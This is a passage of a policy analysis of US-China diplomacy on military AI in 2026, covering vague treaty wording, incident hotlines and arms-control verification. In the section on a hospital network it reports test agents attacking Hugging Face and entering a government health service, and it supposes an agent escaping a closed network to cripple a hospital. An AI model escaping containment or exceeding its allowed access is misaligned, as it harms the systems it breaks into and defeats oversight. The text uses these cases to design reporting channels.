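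But governments do not always say in public what they already do in private. China resists nuclear limits while its arsenal is smaller, and it had good reason to stay silent because a joint sentence about nuclear weapons could look like a first step towards such limits. Jenkins's difficulty with the Political Declaration also shows that a sentence could be hard to get into a text even when few people objected to it in principle. Brookings therefore explains why the two policies matched, but not as well why China agreed to say so publicly after refusing for at least a year.

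Unofficial talks may have helped with that. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University had been discussing AI and military risk since 2019 and had worked on a shared glossary of AI terms so that each side would know what the other meant. After the official arms-control talks stopped in July 2024, private meetings were one of the few places where Americans and Chinese could still discuss nuclear weapons at length. Those meetings could have reassured Chinese officials that the sentence would not commit China to anything more.

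This mechanism is plausible, but no public evidence shows that any particular meeting changed a decision in Beijing. Shanahan also has a stake in the claim, having spent years on these talks. Kennedy's more modest description, that the talks prepare the ground, fits the evidence better than "only possible". A document or a Chinese official's memoir tracing the Lima wording to an unofficial meeting would considerably strengthen Shanahan's claim.

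### When vague words help

Diplomats sometimes use *deliberate ambiguity*, choosing words because each side can read them differently. Both governments usually know what they are doing, even if it can look dishonest. Speaking to Breaking Defense, Wang defended the Political Declaration partly because a non-binding text gives the United States "some wiggle room".

The most successful example between the United States and China concerns Taiwan. When the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. In English, one can acknowledge a position without accepting it. The Chinese text used *chengren*, which is closer to "recognise" and stronger than the term in the Chinese version of a 1972 communiqué. American officials said they would go by the English text. Each government could defend its own version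 at home, and the two have traded and exchanged ambassadors ever since without agreeing on what the sentence means.

Vague wording also ended a crisis in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Beijing demanded an apology, but Washington did not think it had done anything wrong. In the letter that secured the crew's release, the American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission. Chinese state media translated this with a phrase normally used to apologize, while American officials called the letter an expression of regret.

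In both cases the governments disagreed about what the words meant, but nobody needed to know the answer in order to carry out the agreement. The crew could go home whether or not the letter was an apology. A vague text is much riskier when it is supposed to tell soldiers or spies what they may not do, because they have to interpret it every day and the other side will judge them by its own interpretation. (The clause on missile silos in SALT I had this fault by accident.)

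### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Obama and Xi's agreement on hacking shows the risk. For years, American companies had complained that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with such thefts, and in the summer of 2015 officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions. Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington that September, he sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to negotiate.

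The two presidents agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". American negotiators needed the word "intent" because their own intelligence agencies break into foreign companies. Washington says it does this for national security, for example to learn about weapons sales, and does not pass what it finds to American firms. The United States would not have signed a ban on all hacking of companies, because that would have covered this spying too. The wording also did not cover traditional espionage, including the theft of more than 20 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which had become public that year and which American officials blamed on China.

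But nobody can tell from a stolen file why it was taken. Suppose Chinese hackers copy an American company's designs for a jet engine, and a state-owned manufacturer later builds a similar one for both airliners and bombers. Beijing could say it wanted the designs for its air force, a purpose the promise does not forbid. Washington would need evidence of who asked for the theft and why, and might have to expose its own spies to produce it.

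In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins it attributed to groups in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years, but the decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought the causes included Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American threats. It also warned that the remaining groups were becoming more careful, so some of the drop may have been break-ins that went undetected.

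The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies through the firms that managed their computer networks. American officials called the theft a breach of the 2015 promise, and Beijing denied the accusation.

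The former officials in Kimmel's poll had this record in mind when they doubted that AI agreements with China would work. Their verdict is a bit harsh, because the promise probably contributed to a drop in hacking while the threat of sanctions was fresh. Its wording made later breaches easier to deny, but clearer wording might not have prevented them, since by 2018 the two countries were in a trade war and Beijing had less reason to please Washington.

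### The 2026 understanding on military AI

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is much vaguer than either of these texts, because the public knows it only from later accounts. The American accounts, given within two days of each other, differ slightly.

Trump spoke first, to NBC on the day of the meeting. He said that he and Xi thought it good to have some limits on AI, at least at a minimal level, according to the Hong Kong news report *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (張, 2026). Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. The next day Bessent gave CNBC the version about military decisions, which he described as something the presidents had already agreed. Trump then told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" at a later point, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers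 few results* (2026). He gave no details or date.

Bessent's wording also varied within the interview. In The Straits Times' report, he speaks first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of a "major military operation", phrases that would allow quite different things.

| Situation | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy for "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
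|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down an incoming missile | Forbidden, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Allowed, if one shot is not "major" | Allowed |
| Drones pick their own targets in a large attack that a general ordered | Forbidden, unless the general's order counts | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Software starts a large attack by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

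The broadest phrase is hard to take literally. Since 1980, the US Navy has had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would often be too slow. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. The narrowest phrase would change almost nothing, since neither country is known to want software that could start a war by itself. If Trump was right that he and Xi did not discuss definitions, they cannot have chosen between these readings.

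"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who watches a screen while software chooses targets is involved, but has little control without the time and information to say no.

### What Beijing has confirmed

The Chinese readout supports only part of Bessent's account. HotNews.ro's Romanian summary, *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, presents the call to keep AI always under human control as Xi's own proposal. The proposal uses the stronger word, "control", but does not mention the military. On what the two sides agreed, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports only that the readout includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

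Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reported that Xi had already used the same phrase during his September visit to Washington, where he also told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Its repetition in November is therefore weak evidence of a new agreement about armed forces.

China did not at first confirm the AI agreement that Bessent described, because it preferred to wait for the presidents to announce it. In September Bessent said that he and He Lifeng had agreed on a formal channel for AI, including an emergency line. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this on 24 September, the spokesman Guo Jiakun referred the question to "the competent department", according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？外交部回应* (2026). Within days the Chinese government included the channel in its own list of summit results, confirming Bessent's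 account.

Human control had also been on the American agenda before Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent included it among the dialogue's aims in his speech of 10 November. So Trump probably raised the subject, and Xi probably agreed in general terms. They are much less likely to have agreed on anything a military lawyer could turn into an order.

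In 2024, Biden's officials got a narrow sentence into both the American and Chinese readouts, so anyone can check what China accepted. Bessent described a far wider commitment, but the Chinese readout contains nothing about military decisions. Chinese diplomats could also interpret that commitment using their government's existing definition of autonomous weapons, which is so narrow that it excludes nearly everything an army would want to build.

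A useful text would have to start from particular situations. Kitsch Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI mistake could start or worsen a war, and that people "should do this homework before paying a terrible price". The two sides could consider software that mistakes a fishing fleet in the Taiwan Strait for a landing force and recommends an attack. They would have to say who may approve the attack, what that person must see first, and whether the rule changes once fighting has begun. Unofficial talks would suit this work because retired officers can discuss such cases without disclosing their governments' war plans. Beran said before the September summit that her organisation would try to use whatever the two presidents said together as a starting point for its next meeting on AI.

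### Two names for one dialogue

Washington and Beijing use different names for their talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government had already announced an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and still uses that term. Its September readout also refers to continuing a dialogue, as Stan notes, whereas Washington presented the talks as a new achievement.

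The two governments differ even on whether they agreed on the name. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. When a reporter asked about this on 26 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to China Military Online's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson kept using "artificial intelligence" and suggested that all sides discuss the matter further and seek consensus. By November, Trump was saying that Xi liked his term, KJZZ reports.

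The ministry's reply was skilful. It let the White House claim a success that Trump plainly valued, while China conceded nothing and its officials did not have to adopt any new vocabulary. Each government can use its own word at home, as with "acknowledged" in 1979.

The difference will matter more if the dialogue produces rules. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, which does not yet exist. VOA's report on the Shenzhen understanding uses "SI" for the AI that armies already have, but then quotes Meta's Alexandr Wang on superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". If a text requires humans to control super intelligence, a commander could argue that the rule does not apply to the targeting software on his ships. Negotiators could prevent this by adding a line stating that both names cover the same systems. Beijing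 would then have to accept, in a joint text, a term that it has so far only said it respects.

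## Warning channels for AI emergencies

The most concrete thing Washington and Beijing have agreed on in their 2026 talks is a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is a confidence-building measure, a step that makes the two sides less likely to misread each other but does not limit what either can build. The United States and the Soviet Union used three kinds of confidence-building measure. A leaders' hotline carries messages between heads of government in a crisis. A notification centre has staff who exchange routine and urgent messages around the clock. Rules of conduct set out how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, so that fewer incidents occur.

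### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram. The ambassador later recalled that his staff could only pray the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). In June 1963, eight months after the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line.

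The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages rather than phone calls. Each side typed its message in its own language, a machine encoded it, and operators at the other end translated it for their leader. Writing gave both leaders time to think and made mistranslations easier to catch than in a live conversation. Operators tested the line every hour, sometimes with passages from literature.

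The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told the Soviet premier over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. A hotline can correct a mistake about the other side's intentions, but Washington's use of it had no effect on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when neither side had made such a mistake.

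In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and some planned missile launches. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement between the United States and China, which could include notice of major AI training runs and new military systems. The two governments would probably agree more easily to report accidents than training runs, since reporting training runs would disclose companies' plans.

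### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where Americans and Soviets would watch for nuclear incidents together and discuss each other's forces. The narrower 1987 agreement created a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to exchange the notifications that arms treaties required. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on the narrow version. The American centre is part of the State Department, and the Russian one is part of the defence ministry.

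When Russia plans a missile test, for example, a Russian officer sends a notification to Washington. An American watch officer immediately translates it and passes it to the agencies that need it, so that a radar crew that sees the missile knows it is a test. The United States notifies Russia in the same way. Officers in both countries also test the line every two hours.

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. The United States and Russia later exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. After Russia suspended the treaty in early 2023, officials expected its notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level, according to *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023). But both countries kept officers on duty and continued testing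 the line, even with Russia at war in Ukraine.

The officers can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link to Moscow while the United States was raising its forces' alert level. The State Department used the centre to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident in January 1995. As the procedure required, Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry that they were going to launch a research rocket, but the warning never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, the first publicly known time this had happened. Some specialists doubt that he came close to ordering a launch.

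Neither case proves that the centres have prevented a war. Russia might have understood the American alert in 2001 anyway, because the attacks were on television. Zhukov and Gottemoeller, once the State Department's top arms-control official, acknowledge that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. It is better established that the centres have delivered messages reliably for over thirty years.

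### Rules for ships at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and captains sometimes steered at the other side's ships to frighten their crews. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Five years later Warner, then secretary of the navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement with the head of the Soviet navy. It requires ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, or shine searchlights at each other's bridges.

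A captain with a complaint recorded what had happened, often with photographs, and reported it to his own navy. The navy passed the complaint to the other side through a naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy. Officers from both navies met each year to review the complaints. According to American accounts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to around 40 a year by the early 1980s. The decline was probably due partly to the agreement, though the Soviet navy was also becoming more experienced.

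The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships. This vagueness did little harm because both navies already knew what good seamanship looked like and could correct each other's interpretation every year. The 2026 understanding on human involvement in military decisions has no similar shared standard of practice and no yearly opportunity for each side to correct the other's interpretation.

Some American and Chinese experts would like similar rules for AI. A US government commission proposed an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, which Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has praised as an example for the two countries. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable AI cyber activities and of infrastructure that both sides would protect. Complaints about breaches would be harder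 to resolve than those between the two navies under the 1972 agreement, however, because a photograph can't show who broke into a computer.

### The calls that China did not take

The United States and China already have a hotline between their leaders, set up in 1998, and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, set up in 2008. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposal by Karson and Koh, reports that American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after the midair collision near Hainan.

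The closest precedent for a call after an AI accident is from 1999, when President Clinton wanted to apologise to President Jiang Zemin for the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government called the bombing a mistake, but many Chinese believed it was deliberate, and Jiang did not speak to Clinton for about a week.

The military line failed in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, but Kimmel recalls that the People's Liberation Army did not connect the call. A few days later, China's defence ministry said the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

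Six months earlier, Beijing had responded to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by breaking off talks with the United States, including those between senior commanders, on defence policy and on safety at sea. China did not formally suspend the telephone link, but Karson and Koh consider it to have been effectively unusable during that period.

China has answered at other times. In late 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming, reportedly over the telephone link.

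### Why Moscow answered and Beijing did not

Ruhl argues that the Cuban crisis gave Washington and Moscow a shared habit of crisis communication that China never acquired. This is similar to McGuire's explanation of why China distrusts arms control, and it is probably part of the answer. But under agreements of 1996 and 1997, China exchanges information with Russia and three Central Asian states about their forces and exercises near their borders. China therefore has no general objection to warning its neighbours, at least where everyone accepts similar limits.

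A Russian officer can accept a notification as a routine part of his job, without his president having to speak to anyone. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link with China are between senior officials and require 48 hours' notice, so every call is a political decision. In a crisis, a Chinese general is unlikely to pick up before the party leadership has decided what he should say, and the leadership may still be arguing about what happened.

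Beijing can also benefit from refusing a call. Refusal shows anger at little risk and keeps the Americans uncertain, which some Chinese strategists value. They suspect that Washington wants crisis channels so that its ships and aircraft can keep operating near China with less danger. By contrast, Beijing had a clear reason to take Milley's call in 2020, because it feared an American attack.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more optimistic. They propose a standing dialogue on AI modelled on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, which began in 1998. They think such talks last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks met at least the first two conditions, but China still cancelled them in 2022. They resumed in 2024, so an AI dialogue may survive a political crisis but be unavailable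 during it.

A better-designed AI channel would remove some of Beijing's reasons for not answering. It should be used often, for written messages that a duty officer can accept without permission. No design can make a government reply, but a written warning can still reach people who need it.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed, in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Bessent, who leads the American side, had called it an "incident line" a few days earlier. He said the two countries would then discuss protocols so that they could agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who do not work for any state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by using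 websites and other software.)

On 10 November Bessent said each government would use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its own models. According to The Straits Times, he said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Neither government has said publicly which incidents count as serious. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they have also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Neither has published a time limit for a warning or a reply. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent talked to CNBC about military decisions and chips, but he is not reported to have clarified any of these points.

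The officials may have settled more in private. They may also have agreed on the channel because nobody had to decide these questions yet. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for talks with other countries about reducing AI risks, and that China has a similar problem. An American negotiator cannot tell the Chinese whom to call until Washington has chosen someone.

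### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a closed network. The agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital's scanners and patient record system stop working, so doctors postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to rented servers in Virginia, where the CIA has its headquarters.

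In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. A month earlier, another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how, after a similar incident, Washington or Beijing would assure the other that it was not launching a deliberate attack.

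If the company knows what its agent has done, the American government could send a short message listing the internet addresses the agent was using, the time the company shut it down, and signs that would help the hospital find any remaining software. Chinese investigators could then check whether the intrusion stopped at that time. Confirming this would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, but it would be better evidence than an ambassador's assurance. The message would also help the doctors get their systems back.

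For the channel to work this well, negotiators would have to settle the following:

- Which incidents to report. Karson and Koh would cover events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is necessary. Is one hospital large-scale? A list of protected places, such as hospitals and power stations, would be easier for a duty officer to apply at night.
- Who may send the first message. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents with its own models, but the hospital would probably notice the problem first. China should be able to ask, "Is this yours?"
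- When the clock starts. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not trace it to its agents until 20 July. A rule requiring a warning within 24 hours of discovery would have produced one about a week after the attack ended.
- What companies must do. Washington would need a domestic rule that obliges them to report such escapes.
- Who receives the message. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department with CAISI in Washington, and the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration in Beijing. Each desk would need someone who understands the technical details and has permission to send a factual warning before ministers have approved it.
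- What happens next. The receiving side could promise to acknowledge the message within an hour, say, and the sending side to stop the agent, keep its records and answer questions. Godek and Elmgren would add a joint review afterwards.

China is unlikely to promise not to retaliate, and the United States would not promise that either. A realistic aim is to give both governments a few facts before they decide whether to retaliate.

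The case is harder if nobody knows who is running the agent. A criminal in a third country could attack an American hospital with a Chinese model that anyone can download. The Chinese government might learn of the attack from the news, and it could reasonably deny that the incident involved "its" model. The channel would still be useful if the developer could help identify the model's behaviour, but Beijing would be volunteering help rather than reporting a failure of its own.

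Karson and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial incidents and arguments over blame from the channel. Excluding arguments over blame is sensible, because a duty officer can't settle them. But in the first hours, when a message would help most, Beijing might not know whether it was dealing with an escaped agent or an American military operation. Both governments should therefore be able to use the channel before they know whether an incident is adversarial.

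Karson and Koh would start with only the United States and China, because the two countries lead in AI and a smaller group is easier to coordinate. They would let other countries join later. Xi has separately proposed a three-way crisis mechanism that would include Russia.

### Secrets and admissions

The warning about the hospital could reveal sensitive information. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full explanation would tell China how to break into American hospitals that use the same software. Since 2021 China has required companies to report new flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence benefits from these reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, so Beijing would worry about its own warnings for the same reason. A warning might also reveal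 how capable an unreleased model is.

But the hospital's own computers would already hold much of the evidence. Chinese investigators could study how the agent got in without hearing from the Americans, so a short warning would often reveal little more. The sender could leave out how the model works, and warn the software's maker before describing the flaw. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends starting with "selective sharing", in which each side gives limited information about incidents and can begin with public facts, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

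The fear of admitting guilt may be harder to overcome. A company's lawyers would expect its warning to be cited in a lawsuit or in a Chinese case for sanctions. Bessent has made this fear more reasonable by insisting that laboratories are responsible for what their agents do. He said OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. He has a good argument, since companies that escape liability have less reason to be careful, but liability also gives them a reason to delay a warning.

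Negotiators could write into the agreement that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility. Governments did something similar after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, but leaves compensation to other agreements. Chernobyl also showed that staying silent can hurt a government, because Moscow lost credibility once others had found the radiation.

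A dishonest government could misuse the channel by attacking a hospital and then reporting that a runaway AI agent did it. Beijing would know this, so it would check an American warning before accepting it. The danger of misuse is limited because the excuse would work less well each time, and a government can already deny an attack without any channel.

If the other side can see the accident, a short factual warning will usually do less harm than silence. A government has more reason to stay silent if the victim has noticed nothing. Suppose the agent had copied files from a Chinese weapons laboratory and left no trace. A warning would disclose both the theft and the capability behind it, and I would not expect either government to send one just because it had a channel.

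Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building from there. Those contacts could exchange a short message every week about incidents that are already public, which would reveal no secrets and admit nothing new. If one side stopped answering, the other would find out during a routine exchange rather than in an emergency, such as a hospital's computers going down.

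## Negotiating how compliance is checked and rules are updated

A warning channel needs no inspectors because neither government has promised to limit its activities. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed to limit how they train or release frontier models, each would want to verify the other's compliance, and inspectors would need access to sites that both countries guard closely. Governments therefore bargain as hard over verification as over the limits themselves.

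### How good the checking has to be

Suppose both governments in the racing table have agreed to hold back, and one considers cheating. If the other detects the cheating in time to respond, which happens with probability *p*, both race and the cheater gets 2. Otherwise the cheater gets 4. Cheating therefore yields an average of 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*. Restraint yields 3, so it does at least as well as cheating once *p* reaches 0.5.

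With these payoffs, inspectors could miss almost half of all violations and still deter a calculating government. But if undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to reach 0.875. The calculation also assumes that both sides agree on *p* and that inspectors never accuse an honest government of cheating. It also leaves out the victim of undetected cheating, who gets 0, so a nervous government may demand much better odds of detection than it needs to deter its rival.

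The calculation also omits the secrets that inspections can expose. Suppose inspectors learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement, and this makes restraint worth *c* less to each government. Restraint is then worth 3 − *c*, and a government that expects *c* to exceed 1 would rather race. More intrusive inspection can therefore raise *p* from 0.3 to 0.9 and still prevent an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work go on in the same building.

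### Seven inspections or three

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air were fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were harder because they can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, the Western scientists first wanted about 650 monitoring stations to detect explosions down to one kiloton, while the Soviets proposed 100. The two sides settled on 160 to 170 land posts to detect explosions of five kilotons and above. Even this system would leave 20 to 100 events a year worldwide that might be explosions, and someone would have to visit the sites.

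Western governments insisted on a purely technical agenda, but the scientists could not keep politics out. The Soviet delegation argued for weeks that nobody needed aircraft to collect radioactive debris. Scoville thought their technical case was weak and that Moscow really feared spying from the air. The Soviets eventually made political concessions by accepting the aircraft, 15 to 20 posts on their own territory and the principle of inspection.

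The science was also less settled than the agreed report implied. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, found that the Americans had based their calculations for underground tests on a single explosion, which later tests showed was too little data. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that senior officials learned the system might fail to distinguish explosions approaching 50 to 100 kilotons. Then the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. By 1963 American experts believed this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 200 or more.

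The diplomats had to turn this uncertainty into a yearly quota of inspections. An American document from the Eisenhower years, published by the human rights group ICAAD, states that any quota must rest on scientific facts and rejects "a purely political decision". In practice, both politics and science influenced the figure. Washington wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory in 1960, offered a sliding scale of 12 to 20 in 1961, and had reduced its demand to eight to ten by late 1962. Moscow proposed three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. In December 1962, Khrushchev again offered two or three.

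Khrushchev apparently believed that this would settle the matter. That October, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told a Soviet scientist he knew from the Pugwash meetings that Washington could probably lower the number of inspections it wanted if Moscow accepted a few. Khrushchev seems to have concluded from this, and from a conversation with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, that three would be enough. By his own account, he persuaded his ministers on that basis and felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more. Dean maintained that he had mentioned only eight to ten. In February 1963 the Americans went down to seven, although Wiesner thought five would be enough, and the bargaining stalled there.

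The number of events that seismologists could not identify mattered more than the number of visits that the diplomats were arguing about. Suppose instruments recorded 20 suspicious events in the Soviet Union in a year, and five were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, seven visits would have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one, and three visits a 60 per cent chance. Both are above the 50 per cent required in the payoff calculation. If there were 100 suspicious events and still five tests, the chances would fall to 31 and 14 per cent, and neither would be enough.

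Real inspectors would have used intelligence to decide where to look, rather than choosing at random. But they might have stood at the site of a secret test and found nothing. In 1963, American scientists admitted to Congress that a careful tester could probably avoid leaving proof.

Daley calls the figures of seven and three inspections political judgments about how much uncertainty each government would accept. That is right, but a compromise on five might not have produced a treaty banning all tests. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss how inspections would work until Washington accepted their number. The Americans had detailed proposals, under which the host country would fly the inspectors in and each search would cover at most 500 square kilometres. Several influential senators also opposed the ban. The treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests and banned those in the atmosphere,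 in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests with its own equipment.

The scientists had been most useful when they had a narrow question to answer. Jacobson and Stein praise the work of a group that designed a system for detecting nuclear tests at high altitude and in space, where the governments already agreed on what they wanted. In late 1959 the governments asked another group to resolve their dispute over underground tests. It failed, which strained friendships that the scientists had spent years building.

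### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated the missiles Nitze had bargained over, allowed the inspections that the test-ban negotiators could not get. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams carried out 114 inspections in the first 60 days and Soviet teams carried out 31. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the totals were 851 and 540 by the time inspections ended in 2001.

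Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants, according to International Information Programs, an American government information service. The Americans chose the plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. American negotiators had pressed for a permanent presence because the two missiles looked very similar from outside, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*.

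Political leaders decided to ban the whole class of missile, and diplomats settled which sites inspectors could enter. Engineers then had to find a way to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 without learning everything about the SS-25. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed an X-ray machine that could penetrate the missile's canister but imaged only part of what was inside. The complete ban made the engineers' job much easier, for the reason Swiers gave when he objected to Nitze's limit of 75.

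Secrecy was less of an obstacle to inspections under the INF Treaty than it had been in the 1960s. Most of what American and Soviet inspectors saw was about to be destroyed, and those at the Votkinsk missile plant were stationed at the gate, away from the production line. Gorbachev also wanted the treaty more than he wanted to hide his factories. But the treaty allowed inspections only for a fixed period, which had ended by the time Washington accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Washington had to rely on its own intelligence, and the two countries never resolved the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

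### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. Governments tried to correct this after the Cold War. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts examined 21 possible measures and found that some of them, especially in combination, could make the convention more effective. Diplomats began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman had a text of about 210 pages. Under it, states would declare relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them, and a government could ask for an investigation if it suspected a violation.

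On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that more drafting would not fix it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) attributes the decision to worries about companies' proprietary information. American officials also argued that visits would endanger biodefence work and would not catch a determined cheat. In terms of the payoffs, they thought *p* was too low and *c* too high.

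The experts had not said otherwise about *p*. They had judged which measures might help, and governments had to decide whether modest help was worth the exposure. Supporters of the protocol complained that American negotiators had asked for many of the limits on inspectors' access and then called the inspections too weak. But the technology made the problem harder than it was at Votkinsk. The same fermenter can produce beer, a vaccine or a weapon, as Daley notes, and the factory around it may contain many legitimate commercial secrets. Other disputes, including one over export controls, would probably have made agreement difficult even without the American objections.

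### What inspectors could check in AI

Like missile plants, AI data centres are easy to find, because they use a great deal of electricity and need visible cooling equipment. But their purpose, like that of a fermenter, is hard to determine, because inspectors cannot tell from outside whether the chips are doing civil or military work.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors would first check whether a company's declarations about its large-scale computing are true, then look for undeclared computing. The table groups the main methods.

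| Method | What it would check | What it could expose | Readiness |
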